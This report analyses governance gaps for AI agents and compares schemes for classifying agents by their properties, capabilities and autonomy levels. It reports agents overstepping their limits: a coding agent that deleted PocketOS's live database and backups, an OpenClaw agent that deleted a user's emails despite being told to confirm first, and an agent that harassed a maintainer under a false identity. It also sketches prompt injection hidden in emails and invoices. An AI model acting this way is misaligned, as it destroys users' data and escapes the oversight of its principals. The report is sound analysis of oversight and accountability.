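# Governance gaps for AI agents: how classifying what agents can do shows where oversight, accountability and auditing fall short

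## AI agents and what governing them requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, choosing at least some of the steps itself. For example, a chatbot can explain how to claim travel expenses, while an agent reads the receipts, fills in the claim and submits it. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), describes agent systems as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools. This software, called the scaffold, also gives the model memory and instructions and runs it step by step. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents how companies and researchers disagree about exactly which systems to call agents, but they agree on this basic construction.

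People now use AI agents to write software, run parts of businesses and handle personal errands. Governing these agents means using laws, standards, contracts and company policies to set rules for what they may do, and making sure somebody can enforce those rules.

### One task through the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin follows a small task through Codex, the company's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness, wraps the request in a longer prompt that lists the available tools, sets out which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user first, and names the current folder. The scaffold then sends everything to the model.

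The model can return either a final message or a tool call, which is a single request to act through a tool. Here it returns a tool call to run a command that prints the README. The model only produces text, so the scaffold has to run the command. The scaffold then appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, such as "I added a diagram", instead of a tool call. If the user then asks for a change to the diagram, a new round starts with the whole history in the prompt. A job this small needs few calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before control returns to the user.

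After an agent edits a file, the same model that did the editing writes the closing message describing the work, so a supervisor who reads only the messages is relying on the agent's own account. The limits on what the agent can access sit outside the model, and they may cover some tools and miss others. For example, Codex's sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

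Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment. Each part adds capability and is a place where someone can exercise control. In its example, a model without tools can read a hotel receipt but cannot file it.

### What changes when a system acts

When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person has to follow it before any harm occurs, but an agent can act without that step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. The two could run on the same model and make the same mistake, with very different results.

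Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that this undercuts the assumption in much existing regulation that AI affects the world only through its human users. They open with a small example, in which Anthropic set its model Claude to run an office vending machine and the business had lost money by the end of a month. The agent had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The loss built up over many decisions that each looked minor. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but this was a poor guide to how it would do at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

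An agent's ability to act also gives attackers more ways to cause harm. An agent that searches an inbox reads text that strangers wrote, and a hidden instruction in one email may lead it to forward the others. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the damage it can do depends largely on which tools the agent has.

### Capability, autonomy and permission

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent has the capability to send payments because its model can compose a valid payment order and its scaffold holds the credentials for the company's bank account. Capability is what an agent is able to do with its present model, tools and access, whether or not anyone allows it to. Someone has also set the scaffold to pass orders to the bank without waiting for approval. This raises the agent's autonomy, the degree to which it acts without direction or approval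 from a person. Permission is what an organisation lets an agent do without asking first. The company's finance manual forbids any payment without an officer's signature, so the agent is sending payments without permission.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials removes the capability they provided, even though the model is unchanged, and adding a confirmation screen reduces the agent's autonomy. Rewriting the manual changes neither capability nor autonomy, because a written rule doesn't stop a payment unless the scaffold or the bank enforces it.

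Human organisations already separate what people can do from what they are allowed to do. A competent employee may still need approval, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil observe in *Separating Capability from Permission*. In their scheme, an agent's capability sets an upper limit on its permission, and the organisation decides how far below that limit to stay by considering potential impact, reversibility and who will answer for mistakes. They applied the scheme to one of ExxonMobil's own data engineering agents, which now has less latitude than its technical ability would support.

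Developers also choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows how they can vary it without changing the model. Usage data are loosely consistent with this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the very longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas run length would have jumped at each release if capability alone had driven it. Run length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner.

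An action that a person has approved may still be irreversible, though approval can be mistaken for a guarantee that it can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes approval, which the autonomy design may require, from reversibility, which is a property of the action itself. For example, an officer's signature makes a payment legitimate, but the money may still be impossible to recover.

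At PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, an AI agent was able to do something it didn't have permission to do. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call deleted the data, and says the outage lasted 30 hours.

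According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The trouble began in the company's test environment, but access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live one. The hosting provider's interface allowed a single call to erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on that same volume. Crane is an interested party, but by his account the agent was able to delete live data even though nobody had decided that it should be.

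### Oversight, accountability and auditability

Oversight is the ability of a person or institution to follow what an agent does and to correct or stop it in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of human oversight on monitoring and intervening, and notes that intervening requires both the understanding to see when action is due and the control to carry it out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) is stricter, calling an overseer effective only if that person has causal power over the system, epistemic access to what it is doing, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who has good monitoring tools and a stop button but doesn't care enough to look fails the last condition. Anthropic describes effective oversight as being in a position to intervene when it matters. None of these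 accounts requires the overseer to approve every step.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an agent's actions and bear the consequences. This follows the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition, which *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

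An AI agent is auditable if someone other than its operator can reconstruct and check what it did and on whose authority. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for auditability with a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential information.

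Three companies could run that agent, each with only one of oversight, accountability and auditing. At the first, an employee watches every draft and can block it, but the system keeps no log and no contract or law settles who answers for a leak. The second has accepted full liability for whatever its agent sends, but nobody watches the agent or records its steps, so after a leak the customer gets compensation and the cause stays unknown. The third keeps a complete, tamper-proof log that an outside auditor can read. The auditor can reconstruct the leak in detail a week later, but nobody was in a position to prevent it and nobody has to answer for it.

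Nian and colleagues would object to the middle case, because they hold that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable. The dispute is mostly about what "accountable" means. They call a system accountable only if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Under Bovens's definition, a company can owe an explanation and pay for the harm even if there is no usable record. But Nian and colleagues have a point about the quality of that accountability, since a forum without records has to take the company's explanation on trust.

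An incident in February 2026 shows that a rule and a watchful user may not be enough to control an agent. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to "confirm before acting". It deleted hundreds of her emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue writes that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The commands appeared in her chat window as the agent ran them, so she had the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues ask for, but she had no causal power until she reached the computer.

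### Governance gaps

A governance gap is a need for oversight, accountability or auditability that no instrument in force (a law, a standard, a contract or a company's own framework) meets in practice. This report sorts gaps into four kinds, according to whether coverage, means, assignment or evidence is missing. This division is a working tool for the analysis that follows, and no law or standard uses it.

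A gap in coverage is a case where no duty applies. For instance, the EU AI Act reserves most of its substantive obligations for "high-risk" systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents do not necessarily qualify as high-risk.

A gap in means exists when someone has a duty but cannot fulfil it. An engineer responsible for stopping harmful deletions by an agent like the one at PocketOS would have had nine seconds to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that such oversight structures create an illusion of control, because they give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Approval prompts can create the same gap less noticeably. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune them out when a task needs dozens.

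If nobody clearly holds the duty, the gap lies in how duties are assigned. Nguyen and colleagues examine an OpenClaw agent that attacked the maintainer of an open-source project after the maintainer rejected its proposed code change. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the only identifiable actor was a piece of software, which nobody can sue or punish. They conclude that some configurations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", but they accept that changing the configuration can make it possible. One such change would be a rule that tied every agent to a traceable operator.

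A gap in evidence remains when someone is able to fulfill a duty but nobody can show whether they did. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a computer can check against a log, such as a requirement that the user approve a certain tool call in advance. The check can find that the rule was followed, that it was violated, or that the log can't settle the question. They prove that the log can never settle it if the rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry. Logging more events without that field does not help. For example, a company could keep the full text of every email its agent sent and still be unable to show that anyone approved them, because its log has no field for approvals.

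The remedies differ accordingly. A new statute can close a gap in coverage, but it does nothing for the engineer with nine seconds.

### Why one standard does not fit every agent

Rule-makers also have to decide how much to require of each agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that safeguards should be proportionate to an agent's properties. They write that without some way of grading agents, governance frameworks risk applying identical standards to very different systems and creating "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps".

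Requiring a person to approve every tool call is sensible for the invoice agent. For an agent that only reads a calendar, the same rule removes most of the benefit of using it and trains people to approve prompts without reading them, a habit they may carry over to the prompts that matter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think periodic review may suffice for a tightly constrained agent, but it is too slow for the invoice agent, because it would find missing money only at the end of the quarter.

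In early 2026, Anthropic estimated that 73% of nearly a million tool calls sampled from its customers' agents had a human in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. These estimates are rough because Claude classified the calls with a limited view of what happened downstream. Taken at face value, they suggest that applying a rule designed for irreversible calls to every call would burden more than a hundred others for each irreversible one, but that designing the rule for the average call would miss those most likely to do lasting damage.

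Some safeguards do not need to be scaled to an agent's capabilities. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That delay is short enough that even modest agents should probably have both safeguards, although a full record of someone's working day raises privacy problems.

Proportionate rules also depend on grading the agent correctly, and a grade can become outdated. The same model may have a very different profile once a developer connects new tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour regularly reassessing each deployment. They concede that consistent measures for doing this need further work.

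*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the World Economic Forum recommends safeguards in proportion to the autonomy an organisation grants an agent. That works as long as the autonomy granted matches what the agent can actually do. PocketOS had given its agent a routine task, so by that measure the agent needed little supervision. But with the access token in reach, it was able to erase the company's live data and backups in one call. A grading based on capability would have put it among the agents that need the most supervision.

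## Classifying agents by graded properties and by the actions open to them

Researchers have classified agents in two main ways. One is to score an agent on a few general properties, such as how independently it works and how much it can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published a scheme of this kind in April 2025. The other is to list the actions open to an agent, such as running code or making payments, and attach safeguards to each. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, December 2025) sets out a list of actions and safeguards developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

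### Four graded properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science, beginning with Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook. They found that all seven include autonomy, efficacy (the ability to perceive and affect an environment) and the pursuit of goals. They added generality, the range of tasks an agent can handle, although some of the definitions leave it out. Each property has six grades. In the grades listed below for autonomy, goal complexity and generality, the "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or a group.

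| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal, so not an agent | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, with no transfer even to similar ones |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
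| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive skills |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight or control | Also creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

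The autonomy scale adapts the six levels of driving automation that car engineers use. At the top grade, A.5, the system is fully autonomous and the principal has lost control, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept it only in a system with contained effects, limited capabilities and robust alignment. An autonomy grade therefore means little without the efficacy grade.

Goal complexity is the hardest of the four properties to define precisely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things to do in parallel. Constraints also add difficulty, as when a search drone must cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. They suggest several formal measures, including computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. But in their notes they place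 GC.3 and GC.4 in the same complexity class, so this measure couldn't distinguish the two grades. They also suggest a more practical measure, the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

### The efficacy matrix and the column it lacks

An efficacy grade is based on how much the agent can change within its environment and what kind of environment it is. The agent may only observe, or its impact may be minor (labeled "constrained" in the matrix), with local and temporary effects; intermediate, with substantial and lasting effects; or comprehensive, approaching full control. Simulated environments have fixed boundaries and can usually be reset. In mediated environments, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and act on it. In physical environments, it handles tangible objects directly, and nobody can simply reset the results.

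| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Above the bottom row, the matrix adds the two scores, so one step up in impact counts as much as one step towards the physical world. A robot vacuum cleaner and a chatbot with a strong and lasting influence on the people it advises could both be rated E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a starting heuristic. They accept that the weightings may need to change and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions.

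A more basic problem is that an agent like the one that deleted the PocketOS database doesn't fit any of the framework's categories of environment. Its environment wasn't a simulation. It wasn't mediated, because nobody stood between the agent's command and the deletion, and it wasn't physical as the framework defines it, because the agent touched no tangible object. Agents that send payments, edit live websites or change cloud settings don't fit the categories either, and companies are now deploying them in large numbers.

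If such an agent has an intermediate impact, it gets E.3 when the assessor classes its environment as mediated and E.4 when physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3 because they describe it as acting mainly in a mediated environment, though they note that it can also shape the world more directly by sending requests to other programs. If they had classed its environment as physical, it would have received E.4 for the same impact, the grade they give to a Waymo driverless car.

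The higher grade seems more accurate for many live systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. By those criteria, a car rental company's only copy of its bookings is closer to a physical environment, such as a road, than to a chat window. Mistakes in a scratch folder under version control, however, are nearly as easy to undo as mistakes in a simulation. A fourth column for "live digital systems" would therefore be of limited help, because no single position in the matrix suits all of them. It would be better to ask whether somebody could restore the previous state, and to use the physical column if nobody could. This makes grading more work. At PocketOS, the answer depended on where the backups were stored, which nobody could have learned by examining the model.

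The choice of column would matter a good deal in law because a definition alone could create a gap in coverage. A rule that began at E.4 could cover delivery robots but leave out agents able to erase a company's records.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring causal impact by "empowerment", an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs. They score it from 0 to 1 and put the boundaries between impact levels at 0.33 and 0.67. The measure suits a robot in a room better than an agent doing office work, whose actions can have large effects that barely change its own inputs. For example, the agent might send a large payment and never look at the account again.

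### Four profiles and what each property asks of a regulator

An agentic profile describes an agent by its grade on each property instead of by one overall level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published four.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
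| Waymo driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, has the same autonomy grade as Claude with tools. It chooses its moves without help, but they affect only the game, so its efficacy is far lower. Adding the grades together would also be misleading. Claude would total 13 and Waymo 14, although Claude is a general-purpose assistant and Waymo only drives.

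The profiles are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and by early 2026 some of Anthropic's coding agents worked for 45 minutes without interruption. Such an agent arguably belongs at A.4 within its sandbox.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each property to a particular governance decision, and that link has lasted better. Autonomy determines how closely someone has to watch an agent, so one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy determines how strict the safety requirements should be, from basic controls in a sealed simulation to full impact assessments for systems that act on the physical world.

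Goal complexity affects whether anyone can check an agent's work. An evaluator can test a document summariser by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote. When an agent trades off several aims over a long plan, there may be no such reference. For these cases, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn to research methods such as scalable oversight, in which people evaluate hard tasks through layers of easier evaluations, and interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings. A regulator could not yet require either method and expect it to work. Generality affects who should make the rules. A transport regulator can deal with a driverless car, but a fault in a general assistant may affect medicine, banking and schools at once.

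### Thirteen kinds of action

Khoo and colleagues wrote the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework for central teams that must approve many agent systems inside one organisation. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

They divide a system into three elements. Its components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. Its design covers how several agents fit together, which roles and access rights they have, and how people monitor them. Its capabilities are the actions it can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it can reach, and there are thirteen of these:

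- **Cognitive:** planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools.
- **Interaction:** conversing; handling images, audio and video; issuing official communications; making business transactions; searching the internet; operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard; using other programmatic interfaces.
- **Operational:** running code; managing files and data; managing systems, including their settings and credentials.

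Khoo and colleagues list actions because listing tools would be impractical. Dozens of products search the web, while a single connection to GitHub, the code-hosting service, lets an agent do many different things. Actions are also easier for non-specialists to reason about. A manager who has never heard of a particular search tool can still see what might go wrong when an agent reads strangers' websites.

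A risk enters the organisation's register only if it combines an element, a failure mode and at least one hazard. There are three failure modes: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The nine hazards include data breaches, unauthorised access, fraud and the spread of false information. For example, an agent with the file and data capability (the element) may repeatedly send the same poorly written query (agent failure) and bring down an application (the hazard).

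The four components, three aspects of design and thirteen capabilities give an assessor 60 pairs of element and failure mode to consider. Some pairs make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or an industry case supports. This limits the draft register to 46 entries, but a new kind of failure will often enter the register only after it has happened to someone.

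The organisation then scores each risk that applies to a system from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those below its own thresholds. A hypothetical research agent in the paper starts with 38 applicable risks, of which 10 remain and lead to 17 controls. A hypothetical agent that builds web apps for people who can't program starts with 48, of which 25 remain. (The register contains fewer than 48 risks, so this example seems to come from a different version.) The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the second agent's extra capabilities, because its company also set a lower threshold for likelihood.

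In scoring the app builder, Khoo and colleagues give the deletion of databases or files an impact of only 3 out of 5, because the app runs in a staging environment (a copy used for testing) and never in production. That score looks less reliable after PocketOS, where an access token took the agent out of a staging environment and into the live one. The score is right only while the two environments stay separate. The risk still reaches the company's threshold, but a company with a threshold of 4 would have dismissed it.

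### One capability from risk to control

GovTech defines business transactions as exchanges of money, services or commitments with outside parties, so the agent that handles suppliers' invoices has this capability. It could fail in each of the three ways. It might misread an amount, it might follow an instruction a fraudster hid in an invoice, or the bank's interface might accept an order without checking the limit. The hazards include fraud and unauthorised control of an account.

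The register lists two risks here, transactions outside approved limits and leaks of the agent's payment credentials. How seriously a company takes them depends on how it scores them. If the agent can pay only small sums to known suppliers, the company might score the impact at 2 and drop both risks. It would be hard to score the impact below 4 for an agent with access to the main account.

Khoo and colleagues sort controls into three levels. An organisation must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or meaningfully adapt those at Level 1, and should consider Level 2 for high-risk systems. For business transactions they list four:

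- The user explicitly confirms each transaction before the agent commits to it (Level 1).
- The agent only proposes transactions, and a separate controller executes them (Level 1).
- The user confirms through a second channel when there are signs of elevated risk (Level 2).
- Fraud detection screens what the agent proposes (Level 2).

The separate controller looks like the strongest of these, since the bank credentials no longer have to be anywhere the agent can reach.

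None of the four is at Level 0, which is odd because showing users a cue that the system may make things up is at that level. Confirmation may still be mandatory for a payment agent under tool use, where the draft register requires, at Level 0, that a human confirm any high-impact or irreversible tool action. But the paper counts tool use as a capability only when the agent can choose between tools, so an agent with only a bank interface could avoid the requirement. The register also lists human approval for high-impact actions under the risks of the model itself, but at Level 1. Whether a person must confirm a payment thus depends on which part of the register the assessor reads. This would be easy to fix, but an organisation that copied the draft as it stands would have the same inconsistency.

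Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. The officer may confirm payments without reading them, and the fraud detector may miss a new trick. Khoo and colleagues also warn about risks that arise when two or more capabilities interact. The invoice agent reads documents from strangers and moves money, and the combination is much more dangerous than either alone. The register lists capabilities separately, so the assessor has to identify the combinations unaided. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the organisation has to add measures, which need not be technical.

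### Whether capability includes access

GovTech counts access as part of capability, so the invoice agent would lose its business transactions capability if the company withdrew its bank credentials. Others, including Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, use the word to mean technical ability alone. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) bases its capability levels on what an agent's architecture lets it do to its own coordination structure, regardless of its permissions or behaviour. An agent that can rewrite its own configuration stays at the top level even if its owner confines it to routine work. The paper's reason is that nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will hold.

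Suppose a statute applied to "agents capable of executing payments". If capability means technical ability, the statute would cover almost any agent with a good enough model, including one that only summarises meetings. The provider, which develops and supplies the system, could test for that ability once for all its customers. If capability includes access, the statute would cover only agents with a connection to an account. The deployer, which puts the system to use, would know whether that connection existed, but the provider might not. An agent covered one day could fall outside the statute the next because someone had revoked a credential.

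A classification that includes access tracks the danger more closely, but it gives a regulator far more to inspect and relies on an accurate inventory of that access. Khoo and colleagues have developers declare a system's capabilities on a form, which a central team then validates. A developer at PocketOS could have honestly left the live database off such a form, because nobody intended the agent to use it. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, a framework from staff at IBM, start from a catalogue of every tool and resource the agent can reach. They suggest compiling it from code and configuration as well as documentation, which is more likely to reveal a forgotten access token.

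GovTech's definitions also partly reintroduce autonomy and permission. GovTech defines official communication as publishing on the organisation's behalf "without human oversight", and business transactions as taking place "within authorized limits". Under a strict reading, an agent would lose the first capability once somebody had to approve its messages. A payment above the limit would not count as a business transaction, even though the register is meant to prevent such payments.

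### What scores and lists leave out

The invoice agent might score A.4, E.3 or E.4, GC.2 and G.2 on the four properties. A regulator could learn from these scores that the agent needs continuous monitoring and can do real damage, but would learn nothing specific to payments, such as that a separate controller would help. The regulator could identify that control directly from GovTech's list, but the list is weak at distinguishing degrees of a capability. An agent that makes one payment a week has the same capability as one that makes ten thousand a day, and the difference appears only if someone remembers it when scoring impact and likelihood. "Planning and goal management" likewise covers both a three-step errand and a month-long project.

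The four properties also leave out some factors that affect risk, such as how sensitive the agent's data is and how many other agents it directs. GovTech covers delegation, and its register includes errors that spread from one agent to the next.

Lassiter and Bent organise their 2026 compendium around five properties: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, they include learning and temporal coherence but omit generality. Leaving out learning is a weakness in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's classification, because an agent that learns while in use can start to behave differently from how it did when it was assessed.

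The compendium is meant to match each property with existing tests. One is the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for making the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. Evaluators could apply this index immediately, unlike the label "intermediate impact". But the index measures skill, so an agent that picked the right command to wipe a database would get full marks if that was the task.

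*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead grades how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Its proposals include limits on agency in particular domains, insurance priced by agency, and a ceiling to prevent society-wide harm. Both main frameworks omit persistence, which would matter a lot to anyone trying to stop an agent partway through a task.

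### Turning many scores into one tier

Organisations often want a single rating for an agent, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is designed to provide one. The framework comes from the Responsible AI Institute and is unrelated to GovTech's, which has the same abbreviation. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity, memory and the number of people a failure could affect, and separately chooses one of five autonomy levels based on the user's role. The result places the agent in a low, medium or high tier, and each tier has its own controls. At the high tier, these may include outside validation and board approval.

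Liu and colleagues put an agent in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension, so that nine harmless features can't hide one dangerous one. They also calculate an average score, which never changes the tier, although they say it separates low from medium. An agent is in the low tier only if it scores 1 on every dimension, and a highest score of 2 already makes it medium. The average can't reach their threshold of 1.5 unless some score is above 1. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level.

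This is cautious, but it doesn't distinguish much between agents. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents and place four in the high tier, three in the medium and none in the low. A tool that only suggests code to a programmer comes out as medium risk, although such tools should be low risk according to another part of the framework.

The result for agents that buy and sell is harder to defend. Under the rubric, agents with "full transaction execution authority" score 3, and agents that only read or advise score 1. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to execute financial actions, but they give their example a 1 on this dimension and a 1 on reversibility. It ends up in the medium tier with the code suggester. By their rubric, an agent that executes payments should score 3 and go straight to the high tier. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and may differ between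 users. This problem is worse because the highest score sets the tier, so a single disputed score can decide it.

### Fixed categories and moving thresholds

All of these schemes classify an agent as it is when it is assessed. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object that the relationship between people and AI systems changes too quickly for this. The same model can summarise articles and, hours later, support clinical decisions. Retraining can change a system's behaviour without moving it across any official boundary. People can also start to use an unchanged system differently. Lenders, for instance, introduced credit-scoring algorithms to support decisions, but human reviewers increasingly deferred to the output, so that in practice the algorithms came to make the decisions.

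Engin and Hand would track three dimensions continuously: who makes the decisions, how far the process runs without people, and how responsibility is distributed. They also name four thresholds at which oversight should change:

- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.
- Understanding how the system works is no longer enough, and overseers have to validate its results.
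- The system moves from giving advice to making decisions.
- Behaviour emerges from a group of systems and no longer from any one of them.

Their example is an AI system for dispatching ambulances and other emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most of the decisions, and it is clear who is responsible for them. As the system scales up, it acts in real time and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers, though the system's official category may stay the same throughout.

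Engin and Hand would still keep categories. Doctors measure height and weight on continuous scales but classify a body mass index of 30 as obese, and lenders move their cut-offs as the economy changes. Engin and Hand warn that categories which shift too often would confuse everyone, and suggest that fixed risk tiers, such as those in the EU AI Act, could set a baseline while the tracking adjusts oversight within it.

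Khoo and colleagues call the idea "conceptually appealing" but doubt that it would work in practice, because it depends on measuring the dimensions accurately and setting the thresholds correctly. Engin and Hand concede that measurement is unsolved. They suggest, for example, that a hospital could record how often clinicians override a diagnostic system and treat a falling rate as a sign that authority is passing to the machine. But the rate would also fall if the system got better. To tell the two apart, the hospital might have to plant known errors and see whether anyone caught them.

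It is much easier to establish whether an agent can run code or send a payment, and this is the best argument for GovTech's approach. But the approach still relies on judgment to score impact and likelihood, and the organisation has to set thresholds for those scores too. A new review of the invoice agent's capabilities also wouldn't reveal that the officer who signs off its payments had stopped reading them, because the agent's tools and access would not have changed.

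## Autonomy levels: the user's role, the organisation's permission and the place in a workflow

Researchers, companies and standards bodies also rank agents by autonomy alone, usually in about five levels. The scales look alike, but "level 3" may describe the role a developer gives the user, the freedom an organisation allows the agent, or how much of the program the model controls. The same agent can therefore be correctly rated at different levels on different scales.

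### The driving scale

Liu and colleagues trace the idea of graduated autonomy to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known such scale is now J3016, which the engineering standards body SAE publishes for road vehicles and which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation).

In SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the level depends on the role the system's design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same logic, an officer who signs off an invoice agent's payments without reading them still has the role of approver. Such a level describes what a person is supposed to do, so a regulator has to check separately whether they do it.

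The level also describes the feature in use, not the whole vehicle, since one car may offer several features at different levels. Similarly, many coding agents let the user either approve each edit or let the agent run on its own, so the same product can operate at different levels.

SAE had the advantage of defining autonomy levels for a single task, driving. People who adapted these levels to AI agents had to decide what to measure, and they made different choices.

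### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out five levels based on how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They illustrate the levels with one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared. The model, tools and request are the same at every level.

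| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans the work and invokes or approves each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads reports while the user analyses data | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking which topics to pursue | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
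| L4 | Approver | Chooses its own sources and data, asking only for logins and sign-off | Approves consequential actions and can set in advance which ones need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read a log and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator could run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy and little agency, while one with dozens of tools could have low autonomy because it constantly stops to ask for feedback.

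The claim that autonomy can be set separately from capability holds better for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can nearly always make a capable agent check with the user more often, but letting a weak agent skip those checks won't make it able to finish a hard task. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and their examples of less capable agents running alone involve simple, well-defined work.

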